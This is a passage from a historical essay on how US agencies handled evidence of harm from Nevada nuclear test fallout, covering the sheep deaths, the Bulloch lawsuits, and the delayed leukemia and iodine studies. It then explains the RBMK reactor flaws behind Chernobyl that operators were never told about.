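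On 6 January 1954 the AEC announced that it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed the sheep. It said that the Public Health Service and the federal livestock bureau agreed, and that Utah's health department had reviewed the report. The department had not concurred, and the announcement did not indicate that three of the first investigators had dissented. Brower remembered experts "constantly" coming to tell the ranchers that the radiation levels were too low. When Doug Clark, a rancher and city councilman, asked about radiation in the sheep's internal organs, somebody called him a "dumb sheepman".

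### Testing resumes in 1955

The AEC planned another series in Nevada, Operation Teapot, for early 1955. In January it issued a booklet for people living nearby, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region*, in which the test manager called them active participants in the nation's test program. He acknowledged that some of them had at times faced potential risk from flash, blast or fallout, and thanked them for accepting it without panic. This was more candid than what Butrico told people in 1953.

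The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1060* (1955) record that the commissioners approved new rules for protecting the public during the tests on 11 February. The ranchers sued six days later. Their first five suits claimed $176,964, according to a local newspaper report, *Local Sheep Raisers File Suit With Govt. for Loss*. On 23 February the commissioners discussed whether Nevada could still be used for anything larger than very small devices, since the series had already slipped by a week. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who had warned in 1953 about losing the reactor race, said, according to the minutes, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests—nothing." The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that the tests "apparently always plaster" St. George. Later in the series an official told the commissioners that a coming shot might drop slight fallout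 on the town, and they told him to follow the February rules.

Murray's remark shows how much he valued the schedule. It is weaker evidence that he thought the fallout was dangerous, because by 1955 the agency's official position was that the fallout had not harmed even the sheep.

In April Strauss assured the public that the current tests were, "generally speaking", exposing Americans to less radiation than they normally received every few days from natural sources. The Press' *Dangers from Tests* (1955) reported his statement in New Zealand. The claim may well have been true of the average American, but people in St. George at the peak of Harry's fallout would have received a few days' natural radiation in well under a minute.

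### What the judge heard in 1956

Trum, the Oak Ridge veterinarian, was the government's liaison with its lawyers. In March 1955 he wrote to Veenstra that the ranchers were about to sue, and that he would not like to go into the case "divided within our own Corps". He then spent three hours with Veenstra in San Francisco. On 7 April Veenstra drafted a reply maintaining that radiation could have contributed to the deaths. He pointed out that the Hanford experiments had used healthy sheep, and that the thyroid doses might have been several times the official estimate. But he conceded that Trum's group had examined many more samples than he had, and that its judgment was probably more realistic. He never sent the reply. Someone delivered it by hand to John Finn, a Justice Department lawyer, and on the same day Veenstra wrote another letter by hand, giving up his position.

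In May, Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" to sign, which said that Thompsett had reconsidered and now agreed with the AEC. Thompsett, whose animal hospital depended on AEC money, signed it with minor changes.

In written questions before the trial, the ranchers asked whether any investigator had disagreed with the AEC's report or concluded that fallout was a possible cause. Government lawyers answered that they knew of no investigator who "now" disagreed and none who had "now" reached that conclusion. The ranchers' lawyer, Dan Bushnell, already had Veenstra's and Thompsett's original opinions, because the AEC's Las Vegas office had given him its file. The answers led him to think that both men had changed their minds, and he avoided exploring their views in case he made matters worse. Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990) reports that he told the court he had not called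 Thompsett as a witness because, after talking with him for a few minutes, he had concluded that Thompsett "had changed his mind completely and was hostile".

The most important evidence missing from the trial concerned lambs. Leo Bustad and his colleagues at Hanford had been feeding sheep radioactive iodine since 1949. In 1952 he reported on ewes that had received 240 microcuries a day for 450 days. Four of their nine lambs were stillborn, and the other five averaged 2 kilograms, compared with more than 4 in other groups. The ewes had too little milk. In June 1953 Holmes had described most of the Utah lambs as stillborn at full term and about half the normal size, and the ewes as having little or no milk. Yet the Hanford comparison the government gave the court stated that the Utah sheep "showed no evidence of the radiation damage" seen in the experimental animals. Bustad later explained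 that the AEC had asked him to consider only premature births. The ranchers had lost about 20 premature lambs and more than 2,300 that died after a normal pregnancy.

The trial lasted fourteen days in September 1956, without a jury. Bushnell alleged a cover-up. Christensen replied that if fallout could kill animals, it might also endanger people in the area and their descendants. He asked whether Bushnell really wanted him to believe that scientists who knew this would not give their objective opinion. Bushnell answered, "I do."

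The ranchers lost *Bulloch v. United States*. Judge Christensen (1956) held that the government owed the herders a timely warning, had given none, and had not tried to find out where the sheep were. But he accepted the expert testimony that the largest possible dose was "well within the permissible maximums", and thought it significant that the herders, their dogs and their horses had suffered no effects. An official working on the fallout maps, however, had cited burns on horses as a reason to think the maps understated the radiation.

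### The fraud ruling and its reversal

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed many of these documents, and the ranchers returned to court in 1981. Christensen, by then a senior judge, heard four days of evidence in May 1982. In August he ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court and ordered a new trial. He found that officials had pressured witnesses, withheld the lamb study and given deliberately evasive answers to the interrogatories. At least one government lawyer had knowingly taken part.

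He found no "centralized planning in high places" and no motive of personal gain. The officials wanted to protect weapons testing from interference by the courts. Trum, who was mostly responsible for the pressure on witnesses, told the judge that he had hoped Thompsett would withdraw, to save him embarrassment, and that the lamb study "would have confused everybody".

The government appealed, and in 1985 the full Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling five to two. Seth (1985), writing for the majority in *Bulloch v. United States*, held that the ranchers had everything they needed in 1956. They knew the veterinarians had disagreed, they had the AEC's dose data, and the Hanford comparison cited the earlier lamb studies, which Seth considered public by 1953. He also pointed out that every surviving witness accused of suppressing evidence had denied it, and that the officials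 had revised their dose estimates upward. He wrote that nobody knew fallout could form small "hot spots" until a test in 1957. As for the science, iodine that harmed lambs at Hanford had also damaged the ewes' thyroids, but the Utah ewes' thyroids were normal. In his view, fraud on the court meant corrupting the court itself, which did not include one party's false statements or fraudulent documents.

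Judge McKay, in dissent, thought the majority had retried the case from the written record. He reasoned that an appeals court must defer to the trial judge on which witnesses to believe, and that this trial judge knew better than anyone what the lamb study would have meant to him in 1956. He added that an official who wanted to hide a study without quite concealing it might well put it in a footnote. In January 1986 the Supreme Court left the reversal in place. Chief Justice Warren Burger took no part because he had headed the Justice Department's Civil Division when the ranchers first sued.

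The majority's strongest point is that the ranchers' lawyer had the veterinarians' original opinions, but he did not know that the veterinarians had been reluctant to abandon them or that Trum had written Thompsett's retraction. Seth treated the changes of opinion as an ordinary part of an investigation and did not discuss the model letter. His point about the thyroids is serious, but it bears on whether radiation killed the sheep, which neither 1980s ruling decided. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, estimated that the unborn lambs' thyroids had received 20,000 to 40,000 rad. Scientists from two government-funded laboratories used other assumptions about fallout on the range and got results closer to the government's 1956 position.

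### Allen and the compensation law

People who lived downwind also sued. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the federal district court in Utah decided 24 cases while more than 1,100 other plaintiffs waited. He found the government negligent and awarded damages to some of the cancer victims and their families.

The Tenth Circuit reversed Jenkins's ruling in 1987. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice based on policy, even if the official abused that discretion. The appeals court held that the AEC's decisions about safety precautions and public warnings were such choices. That decided the case, so the judges did not need to rule on whether Jenkins was right about the AEC's carelessness or about fallout causing cancer.

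Christensen had ruled differently in 1955, finding that the decision to test was discretionary but that a failure to warn herders during the tests was not. Under the 1987 reading, the ranchers would probably have lost even if every veterinarian had stood by his first opinion, so immunity, like secrecy, lowers the share of the harm that a program bears.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of the site and later developed one of a list of cancers, and more to uranium miners. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which for any single cancer would usually have been impossible. The program lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, doubled the downwinders' payment to $100,000, and extended eligibility to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. The law covers only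 human illness, so it did not compensate the ranchers for their sheep.

### How much of the AEC's conduct can be defended?

The AEC's defenders have a good case on the science of the time. *Radiation Ecologies* (Jessee 2013) shows that the agency's safety staff took their methods from wartime bomb factories, where protection meant shielding people from external gamma rays. The staff greatly underestimated how much radiation could reach people through food. The historian Barton Hacker wrote *Elements of Controversy* (1994) with government support, and he judged the staff competent and cautious. He argued that testing always involved risk, so safety could never be the highest priority. Wolff, who had no evident stake in the outcome, told Congress in 1980 that the 1956 judgment was legally correct because the case for radiation was not strong. But he had never been convinced that radiation played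 no part, because nobody had offered a good alternative explanation.

The AEC's willingness to pay for months of further research at three laboratories also suggests its managers believed the risk was low. But once there was a lawsuit, Trum tried to keep inconvenient witnesses and a relevant study from the judge, which is harder to reconcile with that belief.

These defenses excuse some of the AEC's actions better than others. The failure to consider milk after Harry looks like neglect, if Wolff was right that nobody was looking. The delay in telling people to go indoors may have been confusion. Butrico's instructions are harder to excuse. Officials could honestly believe that 3 or 6 roentgens was harmless, but a reading more than ten thousand times background was not "a little above normal". Butrico and officials at the test site knew that, and residents needed to know it to decide whether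 to keep their children inside. Zuckert's remark suggests that officials were worried about alarming the public. The instructions were therefore suppression, even if officials were right that the dose was harmless.

The January 1954 announcement was also suppression, because it left out the dissent of three AEC investigators. The AEC knew about the dissent, and ranchers and families downwind could have used that information when deciding where to graze sheep or whether to demand warnings. The best evidence of why the AEC withheld it is Brower's account of Pearson's fear of setting a precedent. Protecting weapons secrets doesn't explain the omission, since a veterinarian's opinion of sores on sheep would not have helped Soviet designers understand a bomb.

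The clearest case of suppression is the conduct of the lawsuit, because a judge needed the information and the documents show how officials kept it from him. The lamb study is a more doubtful case, because a footnote referred to it and the two courts disagreed about whether the full results were public before the trial.

The commissioners did not override a verdict that the tests were unsafe, because nobody gave them one. AEC staff had turned the veterinarians' findings into a report that cleared the tests, and that report was the agency's official conclusion when Murray insisted in February 1955 that nothing interfere with the tests.

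## How the Atomic Energy Commission handled researchers who found harm

After the sheep case, the most awkward findings about fallout came from scientists whom the AEC employed or whose work it could read before publication. An agency in that position rarely needs to forbid anything, because it can criticize a draft, appoint a panel to examine an unwelcome result, cut a researcher's budget, or move his staff to other work.

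Well-run laboratories do all of this for good reasons, so none of it proves suppression. Unequal treatment of findings is a better clue. In 1953 the AEC accepted Paul Pearson's low estimate of the sheep's dose, although his report contained evidence of much higher doses. Ten years later it was far more critical when Harold Knapp, a mathematician on its staff, estimated how much radiation had reached the thyroids of infants in St. George.

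### Knapp's estimate for the infants of St. George

Nobody measured iodine-131 in the local milk after the Harry shot. The Public Health Service took one milk sample in St. George in 1953, but it came from a store-bought carton, and most families in the area drank milk from their own cows. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997), a critical account by two members of an anti-nuclear research institute, also quotes a fallout monitor who recalled that the acid used to prepare milk samples destroyed any iodine in them. The AEC gave film manufacturers forecasts of where fallout would land, because fallout fogged photographic film, but it gave dairy farmers none.

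The neglect of milk is harder to excuse after 1954, when AEC-funded research linked radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Tennessee animals to the bomb tests.

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at Caltech, brought the problem to Congress in 1959. Using milk measurements from five cities, he calculated that children's thyroids had probably received 15 to 20 times the dose of adults'. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked the agency for a report on short-lived fallout, and Knapp wrote it. According to Jessee, Knapp used monitoring data from the 1962 tests to calculate the ratio between gamma radiation from fallout on the ground and iodine in milk, then applied that ratio to gamma readings from the 1950s. He found that a one-year-old's thyroid dose from milk could be 60 to 240 times the lifetime external dose from the same fallout.

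Knapp's method gave a thyroid dose of 120 to 440 rads for an infant in St. George who drank a liter of local milk a day for three weeks after the Harry test. Dividing each end of that range by the matching ratio of thyroid dose to external dose gives an external dose of about 2 roentgens, well below the AEC's limit of 3.9. A town could therefore meet the limit while its infants received a hundred rads or more to the thyroid. Knapp added that milk could contain high levels of radioactive iodine even where a survey meter showed nothing above natural background.

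Two other groups were working on the same question without knowing of Knapp's work. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, estimated 100 to 700 rads from gamma readings and the radioactivity caught in fallout trays. Charles Mays, a researcher in Utah, estimated 68 rads from the radioactivity of the air. Mays (1966), in *Thyroid Irradiation in Utah Infants Exposed to Iodine 131*, called his own method the less reliable one and gave an uncertainty factor of four, or a range of 17 to 272 rads. Knapp's range and these two overlap between 120 and 272 rads. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Knapp and the St. Louis group both relied on gamma readings. But in 1966 Arthur Tamplin and Leonard Fisher, of the AEC's own laboratory at Livermore, California, estimated 120 rads.

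In September 1962, Harold Knapp sent a report on radioiodine, marked for official use only, to the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine (Knapp, 1962, *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*). Utah's health department had recently advised farmers to put cows on stored feed and had diverted contaminated milk from the fresh market, the first official attempt in the country to keep fallout out of food. Four days after Knapp's memo, the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman, announced that its radiation guidelines should not be applied to fallout without further study and that protective measures might do more harm than good. It is unclear whether anyone on the Council had seen Knapp's report.

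Knapp finished a full version on 1 June 1963. Gordon Dunning, by now deputy director of the AEC's safety division, objected to it at length. He had drafted the 1953 statement clearing fallout of killing the sheep. Some of his criticism concerned the method, but he also repeated a colleague's remark that the AEC had told the world for years that its operations were safe and "now it appears that this may not be so", and he asked how the press and public would react. Knapp replied that it looked silly to become doubtful only when the theory showed that everyone had been "missing the obvious in a haystack for over 10 years". By then Knapp had left the AEC, and he forwarded his reply in a letter from the Institute for Defense Analyses, at the Pentagon (Knapp, 1963).

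The AEC also appointed a special committee to review the paper. Wright Langham of the Los Alamos laboratory chaired it. One member was John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist who was starting a biomedical program at Livermore. In later interviews, Gofman said an AEC official had told the committee that the paper had to be stopped because it would make the agency look like a liar. He said the committee advised publishing it anyway. Gofman told this story after falling out with the AEC, but it fits the remark Dunning quoted at the time.

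The AEC released the paper with a review attached, in which the committee warned that the paper's "specific conclusions must be regarded with considerable reservation". Mays cites the paper from the printed record of congressional hearings in August 1963, where it fills 168 pages. *Nature* published a version in 1964.

The disputed paper took eleven months to reach the public, which is not long, and the committee's caution was fair because Knapp had no milk measurements from 1953. But Dunning's concern about the press was not a scientific objection, and if Gofman remembered correctly, someone at the AEC tried to suppress the paper and failed. The committee's caveat still proved useful to the AEC. When the Public Health Service quoted the estimate of 120 to 440 rads in 1965, Dunning noted that it came from one individual and that experts had criticized his methods.

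### Weiss's count of leukemia deaths

The Public Health Service cited that estimate in arguing for examinations of schoolchildren in Washington County, which includes St. George. By then Edward Weiss, of its radiological health division, had nearly finished a study of leukemia, which tends to appear sooner after radiation exposure than other cancers.

Weiss (1965), in *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah, 1950-1964*, collected every death certificate that gave leukemia as a cause for residents of Washington County and neighboring Iron County, where about 20,600 people lived. After six deaths in 1959, government doctors checked hospital and physicians' records to confirm the diagnoses and look for missed cases. Weiss expected about 19 deaths over the fifteen years, based on national death rates for white Americans of the same age and sex, but found 28.

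If 19.2 is the correct expected number of deaths, chance alone would produce 28 or more about 3.5 percent of the time. Three of the 28 diagnoses were questionable, and excluding them raises that probability to about 12 percent. Weiss calculated that six deaths in a single year had a probability below 2 percent, but the chance of at least one such year in the fifteen he studied is about 22 percent. The type of leukemia is more suggestive of radiation. Five people under 20 died of acute lymphatic leukemia, when 1.5 such deaths were expected. But about three of the nine extra deaths were from chronic lymphatic leukemia, which most scientists do not think radiation causes.

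Weiss singled out seven people who fell ill in 1959 and 1960 as the cluster to investigate, and wrote that only their long residence in the area connected them with fallout.

The AEC learned of the two projects separately. On 1 June 1965 Weiss sent Dunning the plan for the school examinations. *PHS Studies in Utah* (Dunning, 1965), a memo to an AEC assistant general manager, recounts what followed. Dunning thought the plan was full of fallacies and asked Dunham, the head of biology and medicine, what to do. They concluded that trying to stop the Public Health Service "might do more harm than good to the Commission". Dunning instead telephoned Weiss and suggested there were more valid reasons for the study than fallout. When he saw the leukemia draft in August, he proposed that AEC staff state their objections more formally in the hope of "averting a potential fallout scare".

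Officials considered stopping the work but dropped the idea because it might hurt the agency. The memo does not specify the harm. A likely reason is that the Public Health Service belonged to another department, so any attempt to block it would have been hard to keep quiet. The AEC had paid for much of the sheep inquiry and could shape it more easily.

A letter that Dunning drafted to Weiss but never sent shows that his reasons were mixed. He made some sound points, writing that Weiss should concentrate on children exposed in 1953 because averaging over eleven years of tests would dilute the data and could hide an effect. Someone who only wanted the study to find nothing would not have pointed that out. Dunning also favored the thyroid examinations, "even in desperation", in the hope of getting a better answer to allegations about cancer, but saw no "compelling public relations need" for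 the rest.

On 2 September 1965, officials of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) discussed Weiss's leukemia draft, the school study and a proposed press release with health officials and White House science staff. Eight days later the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) wrote to the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, that it favored such studies but had a number of problems with Weiss's draft. It asked how much leukemia varied among other groups of 20,000 people, which is the right question to ask about a cluster. Another AEC memo, *Review of Proposed PHS Public Announcement of Utah Studies*, called for removing suggestions from the press release that physical evidence could not support. Weiss dated his paper 14 September, and two days later the Public Health Service announced the thyroid examinations.

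The Public Health Service did not publish the leukemia paper. Its *Utah-Nevada Population Study*, an October status report, told the Surgeon General that nobody could yet evaluate the significance of the excess. It also said that since 1962, on White House instructions, the division had cleared every press release about fallout with the White House and had sent the AEC advance copies for comment. The leukemia study stayed in the files until January 1979, when the *Washington Post* reported on it.

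The Public Health Service suppressed the paper by withholding it for thirteen years when it knew the result could be useful. A journal could have printed the paper with its caveats, other researchers could have checked it against later deaths, and families in southern Utah could have used it to decide what to ask their doctors. The evidence that the AEC took part in the suppression is circumstantial. Much of its criticism was reasonable, none of these memos contains an instruction to shelve the paper, and the Public Health Service made the final choice.

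The thyroid examinations went ahead that September. Three physicians examined each child, about 2,200 in Washington County and about 1,400 in Graham County, Arizona, which had received little fallout. According to the status report, doctors told the parents of children with suspicious lumps only that they needed further tests. Time magazine reported a few months later that 3.5 percent of the St. George children had nodules, against about 1.8 percent in Arizona. Thirteen of them had quietly gone into a Salt Lake City hospital, to avoid a panic. The Surgeon General said that doctors had found no cancers and that there was no proof radiation had caused the inflamed thyroids they found. Robert Pendleton, a radiation specialist at the University of Utah, called this "the same old bunkum".

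Mays tried to work out what the absence of cancers meant. If iodine-131 caused thyroid cancer as readily as X-rays, he expected one to four cases by 1966 among the 565 infants who had been living near St. George in 1953. If it was a tenth as dangerous, he expected fewer than one. The chance of seeing no cases is 37 percent if one is expected and about 2 percent if four are expected. The absence of cancers therefore made the highest estimate unlikely but did little to rule out the others.

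### Gofman and Tamplin

In July 1969, newspapers were carrying claims about the effects of fallout on unborn children by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in the University of Pittsburgh's radiology department (Public Health Service, 1969). Sternglass blamed fallout for some 400,000 infant deaths in the United States. The AEC wanted a rebuttal, and Tamplin wrote one at Livermore. He concluded that Sternglass was badly wrong and that the true number was probably no more than about 4,000. By Tamplin's and Gofman's account, AEC officials asked him to leave his own estimate out of the published criticism and put it in a more specialized journal, but he refused.

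That October the two men presented a paper on the legal limits for radiation. Federal guidelines then allowed the population an average of 0.17 rad a year from sources other than nature and medicine, or about 5 rads over thirty years. Gofman and Tamplin argued from studies of irradiated people that each rad raises the rate of fatal cancer by about 1 percent, so 5 rads would raise it by 5 percent. The United States had about 320,000 cancer deaths a year, so this would mean 16,000 more. They soon decided that 2 percent per rad was more likely and doubled the figure to 32,000. They wanted the limit cut by 90 percent.

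The AEC replied that nobody was proposing to expose the whole country to the radiation limit. That was a strong point, since the average dose from nuclear power was a tiny fraction of the limit. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry did not need the allowance, the government should withdraw it.

Their difficulties at the laboratory began at about the same time. Gofman recalled that Livermore's managers cut most of the substance from a talk Tamplin planned to give that December, and relented only after he protested. Over the following months the laboratory took away nearly all of Tamplin's staff of about a dozen. The AEC later withdrew the roughly $250,000 a year that funded Gofman's research on chromosomes and cancer, and he left Livermore in 1973. The AEC and the laboratory denied retaliation and said budgets were tight and priorities had changed.

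Budgets at the AEC's laboratories were tight, and a manager could reasonably have thought that Gofman and Tamplin had drifted from their assigned work by campaigning against federal policy. But the cuts fell heavily on the two of them just after they had embarrassed the agency. Retaliation is probable, though the record leaves some doubt about how far it went. The cuts did not suppress the estimate, which was already public and which Gofman and Tamplin repeated to Congress, but could still have discouraged others at the laboratories from reporting what they found.

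In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee calculated that exposure at the limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 extra cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of 32,000 was about five times that figure. The committee still agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high, and the AEC itself had proposed in 1971 to hold exposure from reactors to a small fraction of it.

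Estimates of the risk from radiation rose again in the 1980s, after scientists recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Radiation authorities now commonly assume about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert (100 rads for gamma rays). For 200 million people receiving 0.17 rad a year, that gives about 17,000 deaths, close to Gofman and Tamplin's first figure. Like theirs, this calculation assumes that risk stays proportional to dose, however small. Regulators use this assumption because it is cautious, but scientists still argue about it.

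### Did fallout cause leukemia in Utah?

In February 1979, a few weeks after Weiss's paper came to light, Joseph Lyon and colleagues at the University of Utah published a larger study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared children who grew up in Utah during the atmospheric tests with those who grew up before and after. In the southern counties, which they classed as high-fallout, the exposed children died of leukemia at 2.44 times the rate of the others, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 5.

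Critics found two weaknesses. First, the exposed children's death rate was close to the national average, and the ratio was high mainly because the southern counties had recorded unusually few leukemia deaths before the tests. Charles Land and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute reexamined the question in 1984 using federal death records and concluded that the low early rate was probably an anomaly. Second, the classification of counties was doubtful. Harold Beck and Philip Krey, of a government laboratory, measured fallout residue in Utah soil and reported in 1983 that people in the populous north had on average received about as much external radiation as those in most of the south.

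Walter Stevens, Lyon and others addressed this by estimating a dose for each person instead of each county, in a case-control study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1990. They took 1,177 Utahns who had died of leukemia and 5,330 who had died of other causes, and used their places of residence to estimate how much radiation had reached their bone marrow. People in the highest group, with doses of roughly 0.6 to 3 rads, were about 1.7 times as likely to have died of leukemia as those in the lowest, a result on the edge of statistical significance. For acute leukemia in people exposed before the age of 20 who died before 1964, the risk was nearly eight times as high, although the margin of error ran from about 2 to 32.

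That is the group in which Weiss's cluster had looked most suspicious. He had claimed only that he had found something worth following up, and he was right. The 1990 study drew partly on the same deaths, so it is not fully independent confirmation, and it does not prove that fallout killed the children in his cluster.

In 1993 Richard Kerber and colleagues also reported on about 2,500 of the schoolchildren of 1965, calculating their doses partly from interviews about the milk they had drunk. They found 19 thyroid tumors, benign and malignant, and the risk rose with the dose. Those who had received more than 40 rads were about 3.4 times as likely to have a tumor as those with the lowest doses. The results supported Knapp's warning about milk, though the small number of tumors left the size of the risk uncertain.

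### The National Cancer Institute's iodine study

In the early 1980s Congress ordered a nationwide estimate of iodine-131 doses, which the National Cancer Institute calculated county by county from weather records and data on milk production and consumption. The institute released its first results on 1 August 1997. It estimated that American children received an average thyroid dose of 6 to 14 rads, and 27 to 112 rads in the 24 worst counties. Some of those counties were far from Nevada but had received fallout in rain. Ortmeyer and Makhijani report that the institute projected 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers, about 30 percent of them already diagnosed.

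They also write that children received 15 to 70 times the dose previously reported to Congress. The new estimate is 6 to 14 rads, while the earlier one, 0.2 to 0.4 rads, dates to Lewis's testimony in 1959. Part of the gap comes from counting more years, because Lewis used a single year of milk measurements and the new figures add up all the tests. Much of the rest comes from the early 1950s, when nobody was testing milk for iodine.

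Steele's *A cover-up over fallout?* reported that the National Cancer Institute had completed the study in 1992. A spokeswoman said that the researchers were "having problems deciding how to make this study public". Senator Tom Daschle of South Dakota, who had pressed for its release for months, suggested that the delay was either ineptitude or a contrived effort to withhold information. The institute said that the report had been incomplete. A congressional investigation, summarized in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, found that the researchers had substantially delayed the release despite data showing that many children had received much higher doses than people had believed.

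Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, and a warning in 1992 might have sent some people to a doctor earlier. The benefit was probably smaller than critics claimed. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended against routine screening, partly because it would lead to needless surgery on harmless nodules. Even so, the public had a right to know, and the National Cancer Institute could have released the doses as provisional. It understood what it had found, so the delay was more than neglect. There is no proof that anyone meant to hide the result, and by 1992 the government no longer had an atmospheric testing program to protect.

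| Finding | On paper | Public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp's iodine doses in St. George | September 1962 | August 1963 | 11 months |
| Weiss's leukemia count | September 1965 | January 1979 | 13 years |
| Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimate | October 1969 | October 1969 | None |
| National Cancer Institute's iodine doses | 1992 | August 1997 | 5 years |

The delays had little to do with how alarming the findings were. Weiss's was the most tentative of the four and was delayed the longest. Access to an outside audience seems to have mattered more. Knapp's paper reached a congressional committee that was already holding hearings on fallout, and Gofman and Tamplin took their findings straight to a scientific meeting. Weiss's paper had to pass through an agency that cleared its announcements with the White House. But the cancer institute had no weapons program to defend and still took five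 years, so ordinary bureaucratic caution may account for some of Weiss's thirteen-year delay.

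## RBMK reactor flaws that the operators were not told about

Soviet reactor physicists who found a flaw in the RBMK had little choice but to write to the institutes and ministries that had built it, whereas American scientists who found harm from fallout could sometimes get a hearing in Congress or at a scientific meeting. In late 1983, some of the Soviet physicists found that the RBMK's emergency shutdown system could, in certain conditions, raise the reactor's power before lowering it. On 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button under those conditions, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

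The main evidence about who knew of the flaw is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. It was the second report on the accident by INSAG, a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The report was published with the findings of a Soviet commission that the state nuclear inspectorate set up in 1990 under Nikolai Shteynberg, an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl. The commission examined design files and letters that few outsiders have seen, and it judged the plant's staff more leniently than INSAG did.

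### How an RBMK could run away

A reactor runs at constant power when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance, and power rises when it is positive. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons. They have time to do so because a small share of the neutrons (β, about half a percent in a working RBMK) emerges seconds after the fission that led to them. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times in a second.

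Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. In most power reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so boiling can speed up the reaction. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam.

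In an RBMK with new fuel, the void coefficient was slightly negative. It rose as the fuel burned and the operators removed the fixed absorbers that came with the first load, until each extra percentage point of steam added between 2.0 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ of reactivity. At that rate, 20 to 25 extra percentage points of steam would add one β, and boiling all the water away would add 0.020 to 0.025, or four to five times β. The designers had calculated that if a main pipe burst, reactivity would rise to only 2β as the water boiled, then fall below zero and shut the reactor down. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had pointed to about 5β by 1977.

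Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which counteracts the reactivity added by steam, and at high power this usually kept the reactor stable. According to the IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, the steam's effect outweighed the fuel's below about 20 percent of full power. Shteynberg's commission found that before the accident nobody had calculated or measured the void coefficient at less than half power.

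The operating reactivity margin is the extra reactivity the reactor would gain if the operators pulled out every control rod, counted in standard rods. Chernobyl Unit 4 had 211 rods. Its rules required a margin of at least 26 to 30 at full power and immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15. The margin shrinks after a drop in power because xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and the operators have to raise rods to compensate. They understood the margin as a measure of how well they could even out the power across a core nearly 12 meters wide. Their instructions did not mention that the void coefficient rose as the margin fell, or that a low margin could disable the emergency shutdown. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and no alarm went off when it was too low.

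The shutdown problem came from the design of the control rods. Most had a five-meter absorber with a length of graphite hanging below it on a linkage. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the absorber, which gave each rod a stronger effect. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core while the absorber was just entering at the top. Engineers call this the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown). At 0.4 meters a second, a rod took about three seconds to clear the lower column of water and 18 to travel all the way down.

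A few fully raised rods did little harm, but at a very low margin nearly all the rods were fully raised. In Soviet calculations made after the accident, inserting the rods cut reactivity strongly at a margin of 30, removed less than one β in the first six seconds at a margin of 15, and added reactivity for the first eight seconds at a margin of 7. The 1965 draft design had seven-meter absorbers that covered the whole height of the core, but the designers shortened them in later versions.

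### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel in the first Leningrad reactor ruptured and radioactive material escaped. Before the rupture, the operators had let the reactivity margin fall well below 15 rods. Officials attributed the accident to a manufacturing defect in the channel.

The following May, Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry responsible for the RBMK's design, appointed a commission to work out safety requirements for the reactors. The resolution appointing it listed several unsolved problems, including the reactivity that boiling would add if the cooling failed. It also recorded that the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow physics laboratory that acted as the RBMK's scientific manager, thought the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The commission recommended that the Kurchatov Institute and the ministry's design institute check the calculations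 together. Fifteen years later, Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had carried out the earlier commission's recommendations.

Shteynberg's commission concluded from this that the ministry's experts had understood that the reactor's design caused the Leningrad accident, and that those in charge of operating RBMKs never learned this. That inference is reasonable, but the 1976 commission was worried about burst pipes in general, and might have asked for a faster shutdown system even if it accepted the official explanation of faulty tubing. From 1976 the ministry also acted on the instability by moving to richer fuel and adding automatic controls for parts of the core, though the void effect still approached 5β as the fuel aged.

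A 1980 study by the designers' own institute set out the dangers more fully. It found that a higher flow of coolant made the reactor harder to control, and that a lower operating reactivity margin and longer fuel burnup each raised nearly all the reactivity coefficients. It also found that low power could distort the power distribution so severely that one region ran at more than ten times the average. All four conditions were present at Chernobyl on the night of the accident. The designers used the study in the safety analysis for two new units at Chernobyl, but the staff running the existing units got no warning based on it.

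### The KGB and the 1982 accident at Chernobyl

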